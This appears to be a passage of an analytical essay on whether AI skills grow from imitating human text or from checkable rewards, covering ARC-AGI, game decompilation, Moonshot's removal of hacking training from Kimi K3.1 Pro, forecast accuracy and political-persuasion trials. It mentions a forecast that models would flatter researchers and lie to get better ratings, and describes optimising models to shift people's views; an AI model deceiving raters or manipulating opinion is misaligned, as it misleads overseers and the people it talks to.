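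DeepSeek made up for the shortage of example proofs by generating its own. A model translated ordinary competition problems into Lean and tried to prove them, Lean rejected the invalid proofs, and the next model learned to imitate the valid ones. The first Prover model was trained on about eight million of these formal statements with proofs. Much of its training was therefore imitation, but producing that many valid proofs required a verifier.

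The progress in Lean is evidence against the data-coverage hypothesis if coverage means text that people have written in Lean. It is weaker evidence if coverage includes the abundant mathematics written in ordinary language. DeepSeek's 2025 system relied on this kind of mathematics. A general model sketched each proof in words and split it into smaller steps, which a specialised model then proved in Lean. Transfer from ordinary mathematics therefore remains a good rival explanation for much of the progress.

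### ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles depend much less on what people have written. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced them in 2019 to test whether a program can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. A program can check the answer square by square.

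ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires several steps of reasoning per puzzle, and people take about 300 seconds on each instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, consists of small games without instructions, so players must discover how each one works and what counts as winning.

| Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | 53.5% | – | – |
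| 2025 | – | 24% | – |
| Early 2026 | 94.5% | 72.9% | Below 1% |
| September 2026 | – | – | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | – | 91.25% | 81.2% |

In the table, the scores up to 2025 and the 91.25% come from winning entries in public competitions, and the others come from leading commercial models. The competition results for ARC-AGI-2 are the easiest to compare. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

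Imitating the internet did not produce these gains. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. By then, a combination of three reasoning models had nearly solved it, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). But the foundation, which runs the tests, argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if the field gives exact feedback and the base model also knows enough about it. Karpathy's formula likewise makes both factors necessary.

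*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes reasoning performance as constrained by knowledge coverage, even on puzzles designed to need no knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that developers have created that coverage, intentionally or not. One way to create it is to have a model invent puzzles, solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms and train on the reasoning behind them, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC's colour code does.

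The winners of the 2025 competition openly used a similar method, generating 103,000 valid artificial puzzles. So for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the verifier helped supply the data that people hadn't written. This supports the verifiability hypothesis, but it also makes the two factors harder to separate, because a high V can raise D in the formula g = c + a·D + b·V.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half to predict the next token of about 1,000 puzzles, without a reward or a large body of text. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Part of ARC-AGI-1 therefore seems learnable by imitating very few examples, provided they cover the concepts being tested. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

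The rise on ARC-AGI-3, from below 1% to 62.7% in six months, is the sharpest in the table and the hardest to interpret. Some of it may reflect how much the models could remember between moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and could condense a long history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it also kept its reasoning. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Some earlier models may have been able to learn the games but kept losing what they had learned.

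GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the extra memory, so better software around the model can't explain everything. General ability and training on similar games are other possible explanations. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that agents built on an open model scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without any training on the test games. They tried a few moves, wrote down which rules held and which they had ruled out, and reused those notes, roughly as a programmer does with unfamiliar software. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team thinks that the same abilities (setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring) lay behind the year's AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes equations. If so, practice on checkable tasks produced skills general enough to transfer to new games, and ARC-AGI-3 is evidence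 for general ability as much as for verifiability.

### Rebuilding the source code of old games

A finished game consists of machine code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. Some hobbyists try to write readable source code that compiles (translates) into exactly the same machine code. Willison, a programmer who follows these projects, points out that even the order of the instructions has to match. A computer can compare the two versions of the machine code almost instantly, but companies rarely publish the original source code, so a model has few examples to imitate.

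Progress was fast but uneven. Willison describes how the decompilation of the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2* sped up greatly after the project's leader, Chris Lewis, switched to Claude Opus 4.5. In February, Lewis (2026) reported in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that the share of matching code had climbed quickly from about 25% to 58%, then reached about 75% and stalled, "this time perhaps for good". By August, he had reported in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days* (Lewis, 2026) that the original *Snowboard Kids* was complete after 84 days, compared with 596 days for the sequel.

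The sevenfold difference overstates the improvement in AI. Lewis had nearly two years of experience by then, and experts stepped in on about 4.8% of the changes that produced matching code. Lewis says crediting language models with the whole difference is a gross oversimplification.

Other projects suggest that the change was real, though. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a three-month effort to rebuild a popular shooter with AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of its functions matched the original byte for byte. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that one community of hobbyists closed in October because AI had made the work too easy.

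AI companies have little commercial reason to train models on Nintendo 64 games, so most of the gain probably came from general programming ability and from having a verifier while the agents worked. An agent can write a function, compile it, see which instructions differ and try again, as often as its budget allows. Like AlphaEvolve's search, this process completes the task without improving the model's ability to do later ones. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the recent burst of projects both to AI and to having an answer to check against.

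Examples still mattered. When the easy functions ran out, Lewis began prioritizing functions that resembled solved ones, so that Claude had something to copy from. This was one of the changes that took the project from 58% to about 75%. The verifier also checks only part of what hobbyists want. According to Willison's page, good source code should also look like something a developer of the time might have written, and matching bytes don't guarantee that.

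### Fiction and humour

People have written an enormous amount of fiction, and no program can check whether a story is good. The data-coverage hypothesis explains why models could write passable stories early on. It is less clear whether they have improved more slowly since then.

In a 2025 blind comparison, Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked only from a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing. This fine-tuning used no verifier, so more imitation of the right text can still bring large gains in fiction. Commercial models had probably seen some of these books already, so their weaker prose may have come from how developers trained them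 afterwards rather than from a lack of text.

Humour seems to fit the data-coverage hypothesis less well. Models have plenty of jokes to imitate, and in 2024 Jifan Zhang and colleagues assembled an unusually large set of human judgments to learn from, about 250 million ratings of captions from *The New Yorker*'s cartoon contest. Yet captions by GPT-4 and Claude fell short of the best human entries, and standard methods of training on preferences had limited success. These models are old, though, and a single test can't show how fast they were improving.

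Public arenas would seem to offer a better comparison. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the arena turns the votes into ratings, often with separate lists for programming and creative writing. In the usual formula, a gap of d points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If a new model beats an old one in 90% of votes on programming, the rating gap between them is 382 points. Suppose the new model is just as much better at fiction, but 40% of voters choose by tastes unrelated to quality, so their votes split evenly. The new model then wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of votes, and the gap shrinks to 182 points. Skill at fiction would seem to have grown about half as fast only because readers' tastes differ. A smaller rise in an arena's creative-writing ratings would therefore be weak evidence for the verifiability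 hypothesis.

Changing the reward gives better evidence. With Motwani and colleagues' changing rubric, a model kept improving at fiction even though the text available to the base model stayed the same, so a lack of good rewards had been holding the model back. This fits the verifiability hypothesis if verifiability is a matter of degree. The main rival explanation is that developers neglected fiction, since a developer that cared more about it could have built such a reward sooner.

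### Computer use and practice in copies

Dwarkesh Patel blamed slow progress in computer use on the difficulty of practising on live websites. OSWorld, a test with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, removes that obstacle. Its tasks run on simulated computers that researchers can copy and reset, and a script checks each result. When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, the best model completed 12% of the tasks and people completed 72%. By September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61% on a corrected version.

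Models improved quickly on OSWorld, which counts against Patel's description of progress on computer use in general as slow. The result fits his explanation fairly well, because developers could build copies for the models to practise on. But those copies also make it easy to record people doing the tasks, and models can imitate the recordings. We can't tell from OSWorld scores alone whether practice or additional demonstrations helped more.

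### Chess without a chess program

Some leading general language models forfeited games at Google's Kaggle chess tournament in August 2025 because they couldn't find a legal move. Both hypotheses imply that such models should have become excellent at chess long ago, since it has millions of recorded games and a perfect verifier.

An older model shows that this wasn't inevitable. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, could play chess about as well as a good club player when given a game as a list of moves to continue. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight found in November 2024 that it far outplayed newer and generally stronger models, including GPT-4o. That is hard to reconcile with the view that all skills rise together. Part of the gap came from the prompts, since Dynomight later got GPT-4o to play much better by changing them. Like the results of training Qwen on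 random rewards, this suggests that a model may have a skill that ordinary use doesn't bring out.

The best remaining explanation is how much developers train their models on chess. OpenAI has said that it included games between strong players in GPT-4's training text, which supports Karpathy's account of why the model's chess improved. Shen and colleagues' small language models also improved with chess training. Few companies have had much reason to train language models on chess, because strong chess programs are free to download. Data and a verifier make rapid progress possible, but a developer still has to use them.

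### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to hold back a checkable skill, hacking. Its model K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial imitation stage, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at hacking as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in mid-training and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the model's weights but kept general programming tasks.

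Moonshot then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code the agent chose. It passed if any of three attempts worked. The scores in the first row below are from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The second row is a rough estimate of the success rate on a single attempt, assuming every task is equally hard and K3 also had three attempts.

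| | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro, as released | K3.1 Pro, without the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within three attempts | 33.3% | 81% | 90.5% |
| Implied success per attempt | 13% | 43% | 54% |

Moonshot's removal of the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still kept 83% of the improvement over K3, or about 72% measured by single attempts, so most of the growth in hacking ability must have come from something other than that material.

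Ordinary programming is the most likely source of the skill. To exploit a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it uses memory and debug its own attempts, and programmers do these things constantly. Michaud and colleagues' quantization model implies that removing documents about a skill should limit how well a model learns it. Here removing them had only a modest effect, probably because the parts of the skill are common in other text and tasks. Counting only documents about hacking would therefore greatly underestimate D.

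K3 also had a good deal of hacking ability to build on. In a test by US and British government evaluators, published by the US standards agency NIST, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. Moonshot's removal affected only the later training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training text.

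General programming ability may not fully explain the rise in the hacking score. On Moonshot's own test of long programming projects, the score rose only from 55.95% to 61.2% between the two models, while the hacking score more than doubled despite the removal. The same improvement may raise one test's score more than the other's. Or the extra reinforcement learning may have made the model more persistent, which would help a lot when it can test each exploit and try again.

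The comparison doesn't show whether the security text or the security tasks mattered more, because Moonshot removed both together. Training two more versions of the model, one with only the text and one with only the tasks, would help answer that.

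## How accurate have forecasts of AI skills been, for checkable and uncheckable skills?

AI had become better at hacking than forecasters expected well before Moonshot tried to hold that skill back. Around the end of 2024, 421 forecasters made a median prediction that the best AI would score 62% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking problems, by the end of 2025, but it scored 82%. Errors like this are also evidence about what drives growth. If easy checking makes a skill grow faster and forecasters overlooked this, they should have underestimated checkable skills more than others.

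### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is a common measure for yes-or-no questions:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, a group of superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) had given this a 2.3% chance, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Their Brier scores were (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. Both are very poor, but a single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen.

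The Brier score doesn't show whether a forecast was too early or too late. A 90% forecast for an advance that doesn't arrive (too early) and a 10% forecast for one that does (too late) both score 0.81.

A tally of resolved date forecasts will also contain too many that were too late, because those errors show up sooner. If someone predicts a milestone for 2035 and AI reaches it in 2025, we know in 2025 that the forecast was too late. If someone predicts 2030 for a milestone that won't come until 2040, we can't know that the forecast was too early until 2030.

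### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested video recognition and the classification of images altered to fool a neural network.

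A year later, the record on MATH was 50.3%, compared with a forecast of 12.7%. Progress on MMLU also exceeded the forecasters' range, while progress on altered images fell short of the forecast. The contest's software may have made some ranges too narrow. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster gave a 40% chance that a wider range would have covered the MMLU result, but thought the MATH result would very likely still have been outside it.

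Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH largely because they didn't foresee how much imitation could still add. The jump from about 7% to 50% came from Minerva, a very large Google model trained to imitate 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Its final answer to each problem was the most common one from many attempts. Minerva wasn't trained on a verifier's scores, so the fact that MATH is easy to check doesn't explain the forecasting error well.

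The 2023 results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had by then begun making his own forecasts, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results fell comfortably within his predicted ranges. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did. The paid forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already have given 74.2% when they made it.

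Steinhardt also guessed where the latest gain of about 18 points on MATH came from. He attributed 11 points to using a larger model and training it better and on more text, and subtracted 1 because the model was trained on a smaller amount of specialised mathematics. The other 8 came from having the model write solutions, keeping those that reached the right answer, and training it to imitate them. If his guess is right, almost half of the gain came from training that used an answer key. On MMLU, the gain came mainly from scaling up.

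### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The table gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the results that AI went on to achieve. QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

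| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so the tournament is closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, but that calculation assumes the outcomes were independent. Part of the surprise was avoidable. Steinhardt notes that in the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would pass 55% by 2024, apparently because they had missed Minerva.

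The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended the current trend.

Forecasts were least accurate for mathematics and most accurate for reading comprehension. This fits the verifiability hypothesis only loosely, since all three benchmarks have answer keys. People mark the Olympiad proofs, but they agree closely on what a correct proof is.

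### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

Expert surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, cover a wider range of skills. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. The table gives their median dates for five of those tasks.

| Milestone | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | About 2050 | Reached by November 2025 |
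| Prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | About 2059 | Proofs by 2026; choice of theorems unclear |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | About 2026 | Probably by 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | About 2049 | Open |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Not yet routine in November 2026 |

The Putnam entry is based on DeepSeekMath-V2, which scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best human score was 90. AI reached this milestone in about 9 years instead of the expected 34, and the essay milestone in about 7 years instead of 10. People have written plenty of both competition solutions and school essays, so the difference is some evidence that verifiability helped. But this compares only one pair of skills, and nobody formally judged when AI could write a good enough essay.

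The theorem milestone combines a checkable skill with one that is hard to check. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades, but Ord sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions.

Folding laundry, by contrast, seems to be taking longer than forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, about five years after the survey's median. The result is easy to check, but there is no large body of text to imitate, and a robot can't make thousands of attempts a minute.

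The 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and that it could produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work. Making a test payment is most of what it takes to check the website, while checking the song requires a panel of listeners and agreement on how many of them it must fool.

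### Five benchmarks in 2025

By the end of 2024, reasoning models had given forecasters a steeper trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on the survey that included Cybench. The survey's 421 participants were mostly early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. The last column of the table shows the actual gain over the year divided by the gain they predicted, so a number above 1 means AI improved faster than forecast.

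| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Actual ÷ predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |

A program can score all five benchmarks, yet forecasts were too high for some and too low for others. Some forecasters who expected a very high score on SWE-bench argued, much as Karpathy later did, that its tasks suited reasoning models and that companies trained hard for it. They were right on both points, but their forecasts were still too high. People who predicted 1.2 or more on RE-Bench often cited fast feedback, and they also guessed too high, although nobody had tested some of the strongest models. On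 Cybench, many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, so part of the error was about the companies' behaviour rather than the skill.

### Sorting the errors

The next table sorts the resolved forecasts by whether a program can check the skill and by how much human-made material a model could imitate. Both classifications are rough judgements.

| Skill and year of forecast | Program can check? | Much to imitate? | Error |
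|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam (2016) | Partly | Yes | Far too late |
| School essay (2016) | No | Yes | Somewhat too late |
| Folding laundry (2016) | Partly | No | Too early |
| MATH (2021) | Yes | Yes | Far too late |
| Altered images (2021) | Yes | No | Too early |
| MMLU (2022, paid forecasters) | Yes | Yes | Too late |
| Hacking, computer use (2024) | Yes | Some | Too late |
| FrontierMath, RE-Bench (2024) | Yes | Little | About right |
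| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | Yes | Yes | Somewhat too early |

A forecast's accuracy seems to depend more on when it was made than on either property. The biggest underestimates date from 2022 or earlier, before people had seen how much language models could gain from scale and then from reinforcement learning. Later forecasts of checkable skills were still wrong, but some were too high and others too low.

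Checkable skills may still be growing faster than others. A forecast error is the gap between actual and expected growth, so forecasts can be accurate even when a skill grows very fast. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was a rise from 2% to 40% in a year, which was almost exactly right.

### Opposite errors on software tasks

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that scaled-up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress on easily checked programming in 2025. In that scenario, the 50% time horizon measured by METR would reach perhaps 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted that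 time horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years.

At that rate, the horizon would have been about 15 hours in November 2026. It was about a working week.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours (posted on the Effective Altruism Forum). Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

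Both errors look smaller when measured in months. METR's estimates passed 8 hours in February 2026 with Opus 4.6, so Greenblatt's fast case was about six months too early. If a working week is 40 hours and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon passed 24 hours around September, so Cotra's January median was roughly four months too late. On the same assumptions, the March guess of more than 100 hours had not yet come true in November. These conversions are approximate because METR changed its tasks during the year, and Kinniment and colleagues say the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

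Greenblatt's larger error was underestimating how much easy checking helps. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compared METR's tasks with software projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on such projects to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. In one of his own trials, an AI system did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on a large program, though the code quality was low.

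A program can score most of METR's tasks too, so the ability to train on a task can't explain a gap this large. Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can use it for training, and an agent can use it while working, by writing its own tests and fixing whatever fails. He thinks the second matters more. Agents do far better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks only the trainers can check, and only modestly better on those than on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

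This is one researcher's estimate, based partly on unpublished trials, but it qualifies the verifiability hypothesis. As with rebuilding old games, much of the apparent growth may come from repeated attempts at a single job. It also helps explain why Greenblatt saw taste and judgment improve much more slowly. On a checkable research task that depended on good ideas, his system made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress.

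By then Greenblatt had raised his estimated probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, slightly above its level before the cut.

### AI 2027 and Patel's change of mind

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario they had co-written and published in April 2025. They found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would be 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. The overall figure depends on the weighting, because 7 of the 15 graded numbers concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75% in the original grading.

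In November 2026 the earlier error seemed to reverse, with forecasts now too slow. METR attributed most of the speed-up it had estimated at Anthropic to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution was 5 months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. But these estimates concern the speed of research at one company and rest largely on redacted evidence.

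Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast the same month. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects it by 2030. A major reason is mathematics, where AI went from barely solving high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel argues that AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress, because companies care whether a method works and have little need for new theory.

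That revision is good evidence that a checkable skill grew faster than a well-informed observer expected, but much weaker evidence about other skills. Patel's forecast covers experts in every field. For fields without verifiers, Patel assumes that automated AI research will find a way to improve AI skills there.

We shouldn't count every revision in November as separate evidence, since many responded to the same METR report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people should have made many of these updates months earlier. Forecasters also still disagree widely. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Accuracy in predicting benchmark scores doesn't help much in choosing between these views, because in the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level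 AI by 2030 predicted the scores about as well as people who expected it later.

### Wei's and Karpathy's predictions

Progress since July 2025 has mostly fitted Wei's prediction that AI will solve every solvable, checkable task, especially in mathematics, hacking and the ARC-AGI puzzles. WeirdML V2 is an exception, and InnovationEval, which is slow to check, is a weaker one. Wei gave no probability, and the deadline in the bolder version of his prediction hasn't passed, so we can't calculate a Brier score yet.

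In November 2025, Karpathy predicted fast progress where AI can practise and slower progress in creative and strategic work. The first prediction has held up as well as Wei's law has. Greenblatt's impression of taste and judgment supports the second, but nobody has measured creative and strategic skills on a scale that would allow a comparison.

Neither prediction should get much credit just for forecasting improvement. By mid-2025, models trained with verifiers had been improving quickly for most of a year, so extending the trend would also have predicted more progress. The distinctive part of both predictions was the gap between checkable and other skills, which nobody can score.

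### Why forecasts about unchecked skills rarely resolve

Steinhardt's contest, the four AI results from the tournament and the five benchmarks from the 2025 survey cover 11 different tests of skill. All but the Olympiad have answers that a program can score. The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of persuasion risk from medium to high. The median forecaster gave this a 40% chance, but the question never resolved because OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

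The closest thing to an exception is helping with biological and chemical weapons, a skill that is slow and dangerous to test. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for this skill to high. OpenAI did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.49. But the outcome depended on OpenAI's own classification, which can reflect caution as well as ability.

*AI 2027* predicted that models would flatter researchers and sometimes lie to get better ratings, but it gave no numbers for these claims, and its authors graded them only in words. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 was also hard to test. It described systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research) had to make this description more specific before assessing the forecast.

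Cotra's list for 2026 comes closest to a fair comparison, because the same person made similar predictions about different skills. Cotra named five things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of the year and expected to be right about four. One was to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI had produced results of that standard by October, so the forecast was wrong if "from scratch" doesn't require the AI to choose the question, and its Brier score was 0.64. Only Cotra can judge two of the others, which were to make a short film that Cotra couldn't easily tell from a festival entry and a text adventure that Cotra considered as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, an acclaimed example.

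So few forecasts about uncheckable skills have been resolved that we can't tell whether people misjudge checkable skills more than others. Forecasters might be just as wrong about fiction or persuasion without anyone noticing. A usable forecasting question would fix the test in advance. One example is whether, by a certain date, readers in a blind comparison will prefer an AI's stories to those of named prize-winning authors more than half the time.

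## Is persuasion learned from text or from rewards?

The 2025 survey's question about persuasion never resolved, but researchers have measured persuasion in large trials. It has high data coverage, since people have written vast numbers of advertisements, sermons, speeches and online arguments. Some of this text includes a record of whether it persuaded anyone. On the forum ChangeMyView, for example, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses those marks to test whether models respond to arguments as people do.

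Verifiability is harder to place. In a typical trial, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. The persuasive effect is

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in a control group

A program can calculate this without anyone having to agree on what makes an argument good. But every conversation takes up a person's time, and people differ so much that one result is weak evidence. Suppose ratings vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two versions of a model, a researcher would need about 1,600 conversations with each. Researchers also can't reset a person who has already heard the argument. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, but here each attempt would involve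 a different person, and the attempt with the highest score might be the one made with the most easily persuaded person.

Training on real people would still be possible, but expensive. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts. That many conversations would cost about £9.5 million at nine minutes each and £12 an hour, which are typical of recent trials. A large AI company could afford this but would struggle to find enough participants. Even with 77,000 people, as in one of the largest trials so far, each would have to take part 69 times.

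### Single messages and model size

Kobi Hackenburg, now at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has led several of the main trials of AI persuasion. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on 10 American political issues. Some of the 25,982 participants read a message before giving their opinion. A message from a model of average size moved opinion 5.77 percentage points towards the side it argued for.

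Ten times as many parameters added about 2.9 points, so the gain from each added parameter shrank quickly as models grew. The leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, weren't significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those the researchers wrote.

To explain why larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the messages' length, reading level, and moral and emotional language. They also scored whether each message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Only this score reliably predicted persuasiveness, and once they accounted for it, model size no longer made a significant difference. The leading models already had perfect scores. So models seem to learn from text how to write a competent short argument, after which more imitation adds little.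 The data-coverage hypothesis explains why models became persuasive early but gives no reason to expect fast growth afterwards.

### Copying successful conversations or predicting success

Unlike a single message, a conversation lets a persuader respond to objections. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss 707 issues with 19 models. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect of a conversation.

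| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for imitation | +1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | +0.4 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.3 |
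| Choosing replies with a reward model (commercial models) | +0.6 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so OpenAI's later training seems to have increased persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale would. But outsiders don't know whether that training used imitation, rewards or both.

The two rows on open models come closer to a direct test of imitation against reward. Both methods used conversations between models and real participants from earlier in the project:

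- **Imitation.** The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.
- **Reward.** They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far the participant's view would move, given the conversation up to that point. At every turn, the Llama model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest prediction.

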